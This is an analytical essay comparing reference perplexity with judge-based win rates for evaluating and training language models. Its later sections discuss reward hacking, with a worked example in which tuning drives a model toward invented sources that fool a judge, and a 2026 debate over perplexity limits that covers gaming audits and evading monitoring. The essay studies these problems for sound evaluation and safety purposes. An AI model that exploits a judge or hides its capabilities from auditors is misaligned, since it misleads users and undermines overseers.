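Someone who trusts reference perplexity could object that these experiments measured it on the wrong text, or compared it with the wrong thing. The five main experiments differ in both respects:

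| Experiment | Held-out text | Measure of quality |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Demonstrations like those used in training | Human ratings and a reward model |
| Zhou and colleagues (LIMA) | Stack Exchange, one of several training sources | ChatGPT's grades |
| Shi and colleagues | Preferred answers like those used in training | A reward model's win probability |
| Qi and colleagues | A validation set separate from the training data | Accuracy |
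| Zeng and colleagues | The Pile, a general collection of text | Accuracy after fine-tuning |

Perplexity on unrelated text may well be a poor measure of answer quality. This is a serious problem for Zeng and colleagues' result and a smaller one for LIMA's. It matters less for InstructGPT and for Shi and colleagues, who used held-out answers of the same kind as the training answers. But Shi and colleagues, like Zhou and colleagues, took their quality scores from different prompts than their perplexity scores. The two scores might agree better if they came from the same prompts.

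**Accuracy and preference.** Qi and colleagues' results would be more relevant if they had compared perplexity with a judge's preferences. Their reward model's scores are a rough substitute, and those had a fairly strong correlation with accuracy. It's tempting to conclude that perplexity must be unrelated to the reward scores too, but that doesn't follow. If perplexity has no correlation with accuracy, its correlation r with the reward scores only has to satisfy

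r² + s² ≤ 1

where s is the correlation between the reward scores and accuracy on the same models. With s at 0.84, r could be anywhere from −0.54 to 0.54. With s at 0.62, it could be as strong as 0.78 in either direction. The near-zero correlations are strong evidence that perplexity failed to predict problem-solving in these models, but they leave room for a moderate correlation with preference.

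If a judge rewards the wrong things, perplexity may be the more accurate score where the two disagree. This is a reasonable worry about LIMA, given ChatGPT's preference for lists. Length bias is a less likely explanation for Shi and colleagues' curve, because they found no significant correlation between the likelihood of the preferred answers and the length of the models' own answers. Their reward model could still have other biases.

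A judge that favours predictable text could also make the scores agree for the wrong reason. Dubois and colleagues cite earlier work in which the perplexity and length of a text distorted automatic evaluations made without a reference answer.

Biased judges can't explain all of the disagreement. InstructGPT's developers had human ratings as well as reward scores, and Qi and colleagues compared final answers with known solutions. Of the five experiments, only InstructGPT's largely avoids all three objections, but it also has the least published detail. The experiments give good reason to expect the scores to disagree after fine-tuning, but they don't establish how often this would happen on AlpacaEval, or how large a difference in perplexity must be before we can trust it.

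### Where agreement is more likely

Perplexity separates weak models from strong ones much better than it ranks similar ones. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He measured the perplexity of their base models on text from after their training, adjusting for differences in tokenizers. A linear formula using only the logarithm of this perplexity and the finished model's release date explained 90% of the variation in the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures general ability.

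The release date mattered because newer models scored higher than older ones with equally good base models. At a fixed perplexity, the index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models overall. About half of the yearly progress was therefore not reflected in base-model perplexity, and probably came mainly from better training after pretraining.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes that AI developers use perplexity as a shared measure of progress and argues that prediction is the main source of modern models' intelligence. The paper includes figures from OpenAI. But *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) explains that these figures cover 13 base models and come from held-out text from OpenAI's codebase. They don't show how well a finished model predicts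 answers to users' questions.

Kaplan (2026) replies in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

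Reference perplexity computed on the finished model can reflect the effects of later training. But that training can also make the model overconfident or change its style, so a rise in perplexity doesn't always mean that the answers got worse. The base model's perplexity avoids this problem but doesn't reflect the later training at all, so neither perplexity reliably measures how much that training helped.

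Agreement also depends on how a benchmark produces its score. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026), a study of models that have been shrunk to save memory or computing power, compares perplexity with accuracy on six tests. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* reports these correlations, where a higher value means closer agreement:

| Test | What the model scores | Correlation |
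|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Whole answers | 0.77 |
| PIQA | Whole answers | 0.75 |
| ARC-Easy | Whole answers | 0.68 |
| ARC-Challenge | Whole answers | 0.62 |
| WinoGrande | Whole answers, after removal of questions with easy verbal clues | 0.45 |
| BoolQ | A single token | 0.20 |

On the first five tests, the evaluator picks the option to which the model gives the best log-likelihood. Accuracy and perplexity therefore depend on the same kind of calculation, so some agreement is built in. WinoGrande excludes questions that a model could answer from surface patterns, which weakens the link between fluent prediction and accuracy. A win rate doesn't use the log-likelihood of supplied answers, so it has no such link to perplexity. The high correlations on tests like HellaSwag and the success of likelihood scores with small base models are therefore weak evidence that perplexity would predict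 a judge's preferences between finished chat models.

Whether the two scores agree also depends on the kind of question. On two sets of factual questions, Shi and colleagues found that models that gave the preferred UltraFeedback answers a higher likelihood also answered more accurately. The trend was similar when GPT-4o marked the answers, so it wasn't just a result of strict word matching. On the 433 mixed prompts, by contrast, the versions with the highest likelihood often weren't the best. A factual question usually has one right answer, so a model loses little by concentrating on it. On open-ended requests like most of those in AlpacaEval, a model can move away from the reference answers and still improve.

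Perplexity is least reliable for choosing between versions of the same chat model that differ mainly in how much preference tuning they have had. These versions often differ little in quality, but the tuning changes their confidence and style. If perplexity and the win rate disagree about them, the evaluator should have people compare some of the answers before trusting either score.

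## Using reference perplexity to guide model development

Developers often have to compare models that can't yet answer a request, such as small test models or early versions of a large one. Such a model may respond to a request for a weekend plan with more questions, or repeat itself until it reaches its length limit. If the opponent is a finished chatbot, the judge will nearly always prefer the chatbot. On AlpacaEval, two models with win rates of 0.5% and 1% would win about 4 and 8 of the 805 comparisons, a difference that chance could easily produce. A weaker opponent would make the comparisons closer, but the judge would then be choosing between two bad answers.

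The probability a model gives to a good answer rises long before the model can write one. Suppose a problem has a 50-token solution, only that exact text counts as correct, and a model gives every token of it the same probability:

| Probability of each token | Perplexity | Chance of writing the solution | Expected successes on 500 such problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.001% | 0 |
| 0.90 | 1.11 | 0.5% | 3 |
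| 0.95 | 1.05 | 8% | 38 |
| 0.98 | 1.02 | 36% | 182 |

The step from 0.80 to 0.90 makes the solution about 360 times more probable, but it would barely show in a count of correct solutions. Most real problems accept more than one wording, so accuracy usually rises less suddenly than this.

### Signal and noise

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measured how much a continuous score helps. They define two quantities for any test:

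signal = (highest score − lowest score) ÷ average score, across models trained with similar computing power

noise = standard deviation ÷ average, across the last few checkpoints of one training run

A model's scores move up and down between checkpoints (copies saved during training), even near the end of a run. Over the last 30 checkpoints of a model with 1 billion parameters, accuracy on the science questions in ARC-Challenge varied by 1.7 percentage points. A test is useful for comparing models if the differences between their scores are much larger than this noise.

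They then tested whether small models could help choose training data for larger ones. For each pair of 25 text collections, they checked whether models with 150 million parameters ranked the two collections in the same order as models with 1 billion. They did this with each test's usual score, such as accuracy, and again with bits per byte on the correct answers:

| Test | Signal-to-noise ratio, usual score | Signal-to-noise ratio, bits per byte | Pairs in the same order, usual score | Pairs in the same order, bits per byte |
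|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder mathematics (Minerva MATH) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| Easy science questions (ARC-Easy) | 21.0 | 64.6 | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Everyday physical tasks (PIQA) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| Average of all 30 tests | 10.0 | 31.5 | 77.0% | 83.7% |

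With the usual scores, the small models did no better than chance at choosing data for mathematics. Bits per byte helped most on tasks that were too hard for the small models, and made no real difference on ARC-Easy or PIQA. It also made some forecasts less accurate. When Heineman and colleagues used small models to predict the score of a 13-billion-parameter model, switching to bits per byte raised the error from 7.6% to 27.8% on SQuAD, a reading test, and from 3.5% to 18.6% on Jeopardy questions.

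Their measure of agreement applies the same score to the small and large models. Bits per byte at 150 million parameters therefore predicts bits per byte at 1 billion, but that result doesn't establish that the score predicts how good the larger model's own answers are. The tests cover knowledge, mathematics and code, but not open-ended chat.

### Choosing the training data for Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI used this approach to build its open models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two sets of tests for models that have not yet been fine-tuned. Base Main mostly scores the answers that models write or choose. Base Easy measures bits per byte on stored answers to many of the same questions.

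The stored answers are human-written solutions for mathematics, the benchmarks' own programs for Python, and the correct option for multiple-choice questions. The team had no stored programs for 16 other programming languages, so it used OpenAI's o4-mini to write them. The largest models trained from scratch in the team's data experiments had 1 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. Base Main was too hard for these models to show improvement, but even models with 190 million parameters showed improvement on Base Easy. The team also checked that models' rankings on Base Easy and Base Main agreed. That agreement is some evidence that bits per byte predicts task results, although nearly all of those tasks have right answers.

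The team used Base Easy to decide how much of the training text should come from each source and topic:

1. Train many models with 30 million parameters, each on 3 billion tokens with different random proportions. The rule of thumb is five models per source or topic, so 24 web topics need about 120.
2. Measure every model's bits per byte on Base Easy.
3. For each task, fit a regression that predicts bits per byte from the proportions.
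4. Search for the proportions with the lowest predicted average, without repeating any source more than about four to seven times.

For web text, the resulting mixture had much more science, mathematics and software. Models with 1 billion parameters trained on it averaged 0.056 fewer bits per byte than models trained on the natural proportions. Bits per byte rose on 13 of the 54 tasks, but never by more than 0.035.

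In another experiment, the team aimed the search at one group of tasks at a time and trained a 1-billion-parameter model on each resulting mixture. These are the models' scores in bits per byte, where lower is better:

| Training mixture | General questions | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural proportions | 1.017 | 0.719 | 0.592 |
| Chosen for general questions | 0.972 | 0.643 | 0.535 |
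| Chosen for mathematics | 0.979 | 0.586 | 0.497 |
| Chosen for code | 0.986 | 0.619 | 0.481 |
| Final Olmo 3 mixture | 0.995 | 0.617 | 0.489 |

Each specialised mixture was the best for its own group, so the choices made using the tiny models held for models more than 30 times larger. Ettinger and colleagues attribute the final mixture's slightly worse scores to trade-offs between goals. That can't be the whole explanation, because the mathematics mixture also beat the final mixture on general questions and had a lower average over the three groups (0.687 compared with 0.700). The team built the final mixture in stages and froze the earlier proportions each time, which may have worsened its scores.

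This experiment used the same kind of score to choose the mixtures and to test them. In *SampleMix*, Xi, Kong and colleagues (2025) provide a more independent check by reporting both perplexity and accuracy for models trained on different mixtures. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, choosing the text by seven methods. They measured accuracy on eight tasks and perplexity on xP3, a dataset of instructions with answers. They added the perplexity test because accuracy on individual tasks varies a lot.

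| Method of choosing the text | Perplexity on xP3 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SampleMix | 46.38 | 47.77% |
| DoReMi | 47.08 | 46.40% |
| Original proportions | 47.38 | 46.13% |
| Conditional entropy | 47.62 | 46.18% |
| DoGE | 48.38 | 45.31% |
| BiMix | 48.74 | 45.09% |
| Data Mixing Laws | 54.00 | 45.31% |

The two scores rank the methods similarly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90. But the gap in perplexity between two methods poorly predicts their gap in accuracy. Data Mixing Laws had 12% higher perplexity than DoGE but the same accuracy. Seven models are also too few to show how often the rankings would disagree.

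A perplexity comparison can depend heavily on which text the evaluator scores. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods for setting the mix of training sources, using models with 160 million parameters. Its main measure was average perplexity on held-out text from those sources, as a stand-in for performance on tasks. Compared with an equal split between sources, DoReMi's perplexity was 0.3 points lower when the sources were scientific papers and Stack Exchange, but 6.9 points higher when they were web pages, code and Wikipedia. No existing method beat the equal split in all six settings.

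Aioli, the method Chen and colleagues propose, adjusts the proportions during training and beat the equal split every time. On the full dataset, it lowered perplexity from 26.43 to 26.19, or 0.9%. A gain that small on books, papers and web pages is weak evidence that a model will answer users better. Base Easy is a better guide to that because it scores answers to questions.

### Masked perplexity on conversations

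Most answers in Base Easy are short or technical. To cover ordinary conversations as well, the Olmo 3 team measured perplexity on UltraChat, a set of model-written dialogues, and WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT. To avoid favouring models merely for imitating a chatbot's style, they left many tokens out of the score. They excluded users' turns, tool calls, and any answer token whose log-probability rose by more than a set threshold when they fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter version of Olmo 2. The idea is that a little fine-tuning teaches a model the format of chat answers but not much new knowledge, so the tokens that become much easier to predict probably reflect style.

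Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of the opening word "Certainly" from 0.01 to 0.60, and of "Canberra", later in the answer, from 0.50 to 0.52. The log-probabilities rise by 4.09 and 0.04, so with a threshold of 1 the mask hides "Certainly" and keeps the factual word, "Canberra".

The rule only roughly selects the tokens it is meant to. Ettinger and colleagues describe the remaining tokens as difficult to learn, but these also include tokens that the model already predicted almost perfectly before fine-tuning, because their probability had little room to rise. Fine-tuning can also teach the model a fact, which the mask would then hide. The team set the threshold by inspecting the results, so another team might choose a different one.

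Another problem is that UltraChat and WildChat were not independent of the training data. The team had used both as examples of good text when training the classifier that rated web pages for quality. Pages the classifier rates highly should therefore resemble these conversations, and training on those pages could lower the perplexity without making the model more helpful.

The team also tried chat tests on models partway through training. They used a plain question-and-answer format and left out AlpacaEval because of the judge's cost. Most disagreements between the chat tests and Base Main turned out to be noise, so the team relied mainly on Base Main. They used AlpacaEval on the finished models, and the flagship, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, had a length-controlled win rate of 69.1%. By that stage the models could write answers worth judging, and fine-tuning and preference tuning had made perplexity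 less trustworthy.

### Cost and precision

A model can score all the tokens of a stored answer in one forward pass, while generating an answer of the same length takes one step per token. Both require a similar amount of arithmetic, but scoring is much faster because the hardware can process the tokens in parallel. A win rate also requires a call to the judge for each prompt.

An AlpacaEval run costs less than $10, which hardly matters when choosing between two finished models. But judging 120 small models once could cost up to $1,200, and judging them all at ten checkpoints could cost up to $12,000. Reference answers can be expensive to write, but developers pay for them once and can reuse them for every model.

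The two scores also differ in how much random noise they contain. In the earlier example with 805 prompts, a gap of only 1.5% in perplexity was statistically significant when the evaluator compared two models prompt by prompt. The same calculation for two versions of a model that answers without reasoning first shows that a win rate needs a larger gap. The standard error of the average difference between the versions is

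standard error = s × √(2 × (1 − r)) ÷ √805

where s is the standard deviation of each version's score across prompts and r is the correlation between the two versions' scores. The values of r in this table are assumptions, as is the value of s for perplexity:

| | Log-perplexity on the reference | Win or loss against the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation across prompts (s) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
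| Correlation between the versions (r) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Standard error of the difference | 0.0079 | 0.0176 |
| Smallest statistically significant difference | 1.5% lower perplexity | 3.5 points higher win rate |

For wins and losses, s is at most 0.5, which it reaches when the win rate is 50%. The correlation is probably higher for perplexity because both versions predict the same fixed text. With a win rate, each version samples its own answer, and chance in the sampling can change the verdict. Under these assumptions, a 3% fall in perplexity would be clear after one run, while a 2-point rise in the win rate could easily be chance. An evaluator would need about 2,400 prompts for a 2-point difference to be significant.

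Both standard errors leave out the noise from training. Heineman and colleagues reduced this noise by averaging each model's score over its last few checkpoints. With this averaging, the smallest models ranked 71.3% of pairs in the same order as the large models, up from 68.9%, based on the average score across 30 tests.

### Reusing answers that a judge has already scored

Suppose a judge has scored thousands of answers from an old model, and a developer wants to evaluate a new one. In principle, the probabilities of the old answers are enough to estimate the new model's average score, so the new model doesn't have to write anything. The developer weights each old answer by how much more likely the new model is to give it:

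estimated score = average of [ p_new(y | x) ÷ p_old(y | x) ] × score(y), over the old answers

If the old model gives answers A and B equally often, and the judge scores them 0.9 and 0.3, its average score is 0.6. If the new model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2, the weights are 1.6 and 0.4. The estimate is half of 1.6 × 0.9 plus half of 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.78, which equals the new model's expected score. Unlike reference perplexity, this estimate improves only when the new model makes higher-scoring answers more probable.

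Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested the method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The old model was Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4.1 nano served as a cheap judge, and GPT-5 graded all the answers to provide the scores that the estimates should match. The weights varied so much that a few answers dominated the average:

| New model | Effective sample size | Old answers typical of the new model |
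|---|---|---|
| The same model with a different random seed | 26.2% | 79.6% |
| The same model with a different system prompt | 0.6% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.7% | 19.0% |
| A deliberately unhelpful model | 0.4% | 25.6% |

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted answers that would give the same precision. For Llama 3.1 405B it was only about 35, because small differences per token multiply over long answers. Even for the same model with a different seed, it was 26% of the total instead of 100%, which suggests that the hosted service's probabilities contained errors.

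Landesberg and Narayan expected that smoothing the weights would solve the problem. It raised the effective sample size above 80%, but the estimates still ranked the models no better than chance:

| Method | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|
| Old answers, raw weights | 38.3% |
| Old answers, smoothed weights | 47.1% |
| New answers, cheap judge's raw scores | 90.9% |
| New answers, scores corrected for judge bias and length | 94.4% |
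| New answers combined with reweighted old ones | 94.1% |

Smoothing couldn't help much because the old model had seldom written the kind of answer that the new models usually give. To measure this, Landesberg and Narayan set a limit on the new model's log-perplexity that 90% of its own answers meet, then calculated the share of old answers that met it. The last column of the table of new models lists these shares. If the share is below 70%, they advise having the new model write fresh answers. Poor coverage and faulty probabilities both contributed to the failure, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

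A developer who wants more reliable scores from a judge should probably spend money on correcting them. Landesberg and Narayan had GPT-5 grade a small sample of answers, then fitted a curve that converts a cheap judge's scores into GPT-5's. With a sample of only 250 answers, the corrected scores put 99% of model pairs in the same order as GPT-5 did, and the grading cost about $4 instead of $55. Any bias in GPT-5's grading remains in the corrected scores.

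Reweighting may still work for very short answers or nearly identical versions of a model. In those cases, a developer could use the probabilities of old answers instead of paying a judge to score new ones. The developer would still need some of the new model's answers to set the limit for the coverage check, but those answers wouldn't need scores.

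## What happens when models are trained to raise either score

Developers can also train a model to raise either score. A score that ranks existing models well may then become less reliable, because a model can raise it without giving better answers.

### Imitating reference answers

Supervised fine-tuning on reference answers lowers reference perplexity by design. It copies the writer's style and mistakes along with the content, because the loss has no way to separate them. If the model gives a reference token a probability of p, each training step raises that token's logit (the raw score behind its probability) in proportion to 1 − p. Training therefore pushes hardest where the model disagrees with the writer:

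| Token in the reference | Model's probability | Strength of the push |
|---|---|---|
| A predictable "the" | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| An opening word the model rarely uses | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| A wrong medicine dose, where the model favours the right one | 0.05 | 0.95 |

One wrong dose in thousands of examples will do little harm, but an error that the writer makes often will probably stick.

For *How2Everything* (2026), Chang, Lo and colleagues measured how common such errors are in a large set of references. They extracted 351,162 sets of step-by-step instructions from web pages and kept 7,000 as a test set. GPT-4.1 judged that 96.6% of the test references would reasonably achieve their goals, which leaves about one in thirty doubtful even after several rounds of filtering.

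In the test by Chang and colleagues, a judge sees the reference and looks for a critical failure in the model's own instructions, which is a fault serious enough to keep the user from reaching the goal. In one example, a model explained how to sell a share of a jointly owned apartment but left out the 30 days that the co-owners have to respond. Harmless differences from the reference, such as a different order of steps, would not count as failures. Chang and colleagues also deliberately contaminated the training data of a model with 7 billion parameters, to see whether memorization could explain good results. The model's score rose by only 3 points. Such training should make the references much more probable, so a model can apparently learn to predict them without becoming much better at giving instructions.

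The effect of imitation on a win rate depends heavily on whose answers the model imitates. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained two open models to summarize news articles. GPT-5 nano then compared each model's summaries with human ones. These are the win rates against the human summaries:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B |
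|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 16.0% | 39.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on human summaries | 54.9% | 38.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's summaries | 83.4% | 70.5% |
| The same, then DPO with the larger model's summaries preferred to the human ones | 78.5% | 72.3% |

A model that imitated the human writers perfectly would win half the time. Llama ended up close to that, while Olmo gained nothing from training on the human summaries. Both models did far better when they imitated a larger model, and adding DPO made little difference. So training on likelihood can produce a high win rate if the judge prefers the writing being imitated. Karouzos and colleagues checked the judge against people only on a different task, question answering, so some of the gain may come from the judge preferring model-written text.

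Training on the larger model's answers also caused mode collapse, in which a model gives much the same answer every time. If the training answers vary little, supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to give answers that vary little too.

### Lowering the probability of bad answers

Imitation gives a model no examples of what to avoid. A method from Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *SimPER*, adds them while still using perplexity. For each prompt it takes a preferred and a rejected answer and minimises

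loss = −1 ÷ PPL(preferred answer) + 1 ÷ PPL(rejected answer)

The inverse of perplexity is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so it lies between 0 and 1. If the preferred answer has a perplexity of 2 and the rejected one 4, the loss is −0.5 + 0.25, or −0.25. The lowest possible loss is −1. Unlike DPO, SimPER needs no frozen copy of the starting model and has no β to tune.

Xiao and colleagues tested it with five base models. Its largest gain over earlier preference-tuning methods on AlpacaEval 2 was 5.7 points, but changing only the learning rate can move a win rate by that much. It also had the best average rank across ten benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which mostly test knowledge and reasoning.

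The rejected answers matter because the likelihood of a good answer is barely affected by how often the model gives a bad one. Suppose a prompt has just two possible answers, each 100 tokens long, and training cuts the bad answer's probability from 10% to 1%:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse perplexity of the good answer | 0.9989 | 0.9999 | +0.0010 |
| Inverse perplexity of the bad answer | 0.9772 | 0.9550 | −0.0222 |

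About 96% of the improvement in the loss comes from the bad answer becoming ten times rarer. A user would notice this, but an evaluator who measured only the good answer's perplexity would see almost no change.

Using the inverse of perplexity also limits the push against bad answers. Log-likelihood has no lower bound, so a loss that simply subtracted the rejected answer's log-likelihood could keep improving as that answer became ever less probable. SimPER's push is proportional to the inverse perplexity, so it is ten times weaker at a perplexity of 20 than at 2.

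Even so, SimPER doesn't guarantee a better reference perplexity. Preferred and rejected answers often share much of their wording, so making the rejected answer less probable can also make the preferred one less probable. Shi and colleagues saw the likelihood of preferred answers fall during DPO while the models' own answers improved.

### Rewarding reasoning that leads to the reference

For models that reason before they answer, developers can use the reference answer to train the reasoning. Developers usually have the model write its reasoning and an answer, then reward it if the answer is right. This requires a way to check answers, and for questions outside mathematics and code, the checker is often another model, which can make mistakes.

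*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) removes the checker with a method called VeriFree. The model writes a chain of reasoning z, and the reward is the probability it then gives the reference answer y:

reward(z) = p(y | x, z)

Averaged over all the chains the model might write, this reward equals p(y | x), the total probability of the reference. Raising the average reward is therefore the same as raising the reference likelihood of a reasoning model. The gradient, which sets the direction of each training step, has two parts:

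gradient = average over chains of p(y | x, z) × [ ∇ log p(z | x) + ∇ log p(y | x, z) ]

The first part makes useful reasoning more probable. The second is supervised fine-tuning on the reference answer, with more weight on reasoning chains that already lead to it.

When a question has one short answer, this reward works much like a checker. If a chain gives the reference a probability of 0.7, an answer sampled after that chain would match it 70% of the time, so both methods give the same reward on average. Using the probability directly avoids the randomness of sampling, but it gives no credit for "1/2" when the reference is "0.5". A good checker would accept both.

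The results on short answers are encouraging. On one broad set of questions, Qwen3 models trained with VeriFree averaged 24.8% with 1.7 billion parameters, 35.1% with 4 billion and 38.0% with 8 billion. General-Reasoner-7B, from the team that built the checker used as VeriFree's main baseline, averaged 30.8%. These models started from different base models, so the differences in score can't be attributed to the reward alone.

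Long answers are a problem because the probabilities of all the tokens multiply. Suppose one chain of reasoning leads the model to give every reference token a probability of 0.7, and a better chain raises this to 0.8:

| Possible reward | 3-token answer | 300-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.34 and 0.51 | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁷ and 8 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| Average probability per token | 0.7 and 0.8 | 0.7 and 0.8 |
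| Average log-probability per token | −0.36 and −0.22 | −0.36 and −0.22 |

For the long answer, both rewards in the first row are so close to zero that the model would learn almost nothing from either chain. Averaging over tokens avoids this. Training on the log-probability also raises Tang and colleagues' lower bound on the true log-likelihood.

None of these rewards gives credit for good advice that is worded differently from the reference answer. When the reference is long, a model could get a higher reward by using its reasoning to guess the writer's phrasing than by working out what the user needs. This kind of training therefore best suits questions with short answers that can be worded in only a few ways.

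### Training for a judge's approval

A judge can reward a good answer in any wording. Chang and colleagues used their judge's verdicts as the reward for reinforcement learning on the instructions they hadn't held out for testing. All three models they trained gained more than 10 points on the test, with no systematic decline on 12 standard benchmarks. The prompt fixed the number of steps, so the models couldn't raise their scores by adding steps.

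However, the test used the same kind of verdict as the reward. The judge, a small model that Chang and colleagues trained for the purpose, agreed with human annotators 80.5% of the time, so some of the 10 points could come from faults the judge fails to detect. The stable results on other benchmarks make damage from training less likely, but they don't measure how much the instructions improved.

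Making answers longer is the most familiar way to raise a judged win rate without helping the user. In the length regression with φ set to 1, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good opponent's would win 68% of the time. Training could gain those 18 points over an even split by making every answer that much longer. The preference-tuned models that dropped on the AlpacaEval leaderboard after length control may have raised their win rates this way.

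Answers also tend to become less varied, because a model wins most often by always giving the answer the judge prefers. Even a slight preference by the judge for one of several equally good answers makes the others rarer.

The judge's score can also keep rising after the answers have started to get worse. Suppose a model can give three kinds of answer. Ordinary answers have a quality of 0.5 and good ones 0.7, and the judge scores both correctly. The third kind cites convincing sources that don't exist. Its quality is 0.2, but the judge gives it 0.9. Applying the formula for the optimum of preference tuning, with a weaker and weaker penalty β, gives:

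| β | Ordinary | Good | Invented sources | Judge's average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 79.9% | 20.0% | 0.1% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 59.2% | 40.3% | 0.5% | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 0.1 | 34.3% | 63.4% | 2.3% | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 0.05 | 5.4% | 74.3% | 20.3% | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 0.03 | 0.1% | 20.3% | 79.6% | 0.86 | 0.30 |

At first the judge's score and answer quality rise together, because the bad answers are too rare to matter. By the last row, the judge's score is at its highest and most answers contain invented sources. A small test before training would probably have missed the flaw, since only one answer in a thousand exploited it.

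Reference perplexity would reveal this problem late. If all the references are good answers, their probability is still rising at a β of 0.05, when quality has already begun to fall, and drops only after that. People or an unrelated judge would catch the problem sooner by checking new answers during training, provided that judge also checks sources.

### The dispute over perplexity as a limit on AI

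In November 2026, OpenAI proposed using perplexity to limit how capable AI models become. The proposal concerns a base model's perplexity on text in general, not a finished model's perplexity on reference answers, but the dispute that followed is about what happens when developers have a reason to change such a score.

Pachocki suggested that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea. Pachocki acknowledged several weaknesses, including that the floor is unknown, companies are hard to compare, and the measure leaves out progress after pretraining.

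On December 4, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The first is that it misses the gains from reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures Kaplan used, with capability scores from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
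|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily raise its model's perplexity without making the model weaker, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply. Developers competing on a leaderboard want low perplexity, but under a perplexity limit they would want it to be high, which is much easier to achieve. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which could be extremely capable even though its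 perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite.

Auditors would easily spot that trick, but they might miss subtler ones. For instance, a company could train its model to give overly cautious probabilities, then restore them with a lower temperature. Auditors could catch this by rescaling the temperature before measuring. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors also read the training code and data, and try to bring out abilities that a company has hidden. Even then, it may be unclear what counts as cheating, since a company could have good reasons to change its tokenizer or train for something other than predicting the next token.

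The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of environments for such training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. As in the example of invented sources, the danger is that training rewards behaviour its designers didn't want.

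Kaplan still proposed tracking pretraining loss, alongside the finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing, but they prefer other ways of slowing development. They worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, then advance very quickly if it was lifted. They are less worried about comparing companies, because a third party could build a shared test set. Faisal notes that each company currently measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the loss curves but not their heights.

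Replacing pretraining loss with the finished model's reference perplexity wouldn't answer these objections. Reference perplexity changes during reinforcement learning, but it can rise while the model becomes more capable, so a limit based on it could reward the training that Kaplan worries about. It would also be easier to manipulate, since a company could raise it just by teaching the model to open its answers differently.
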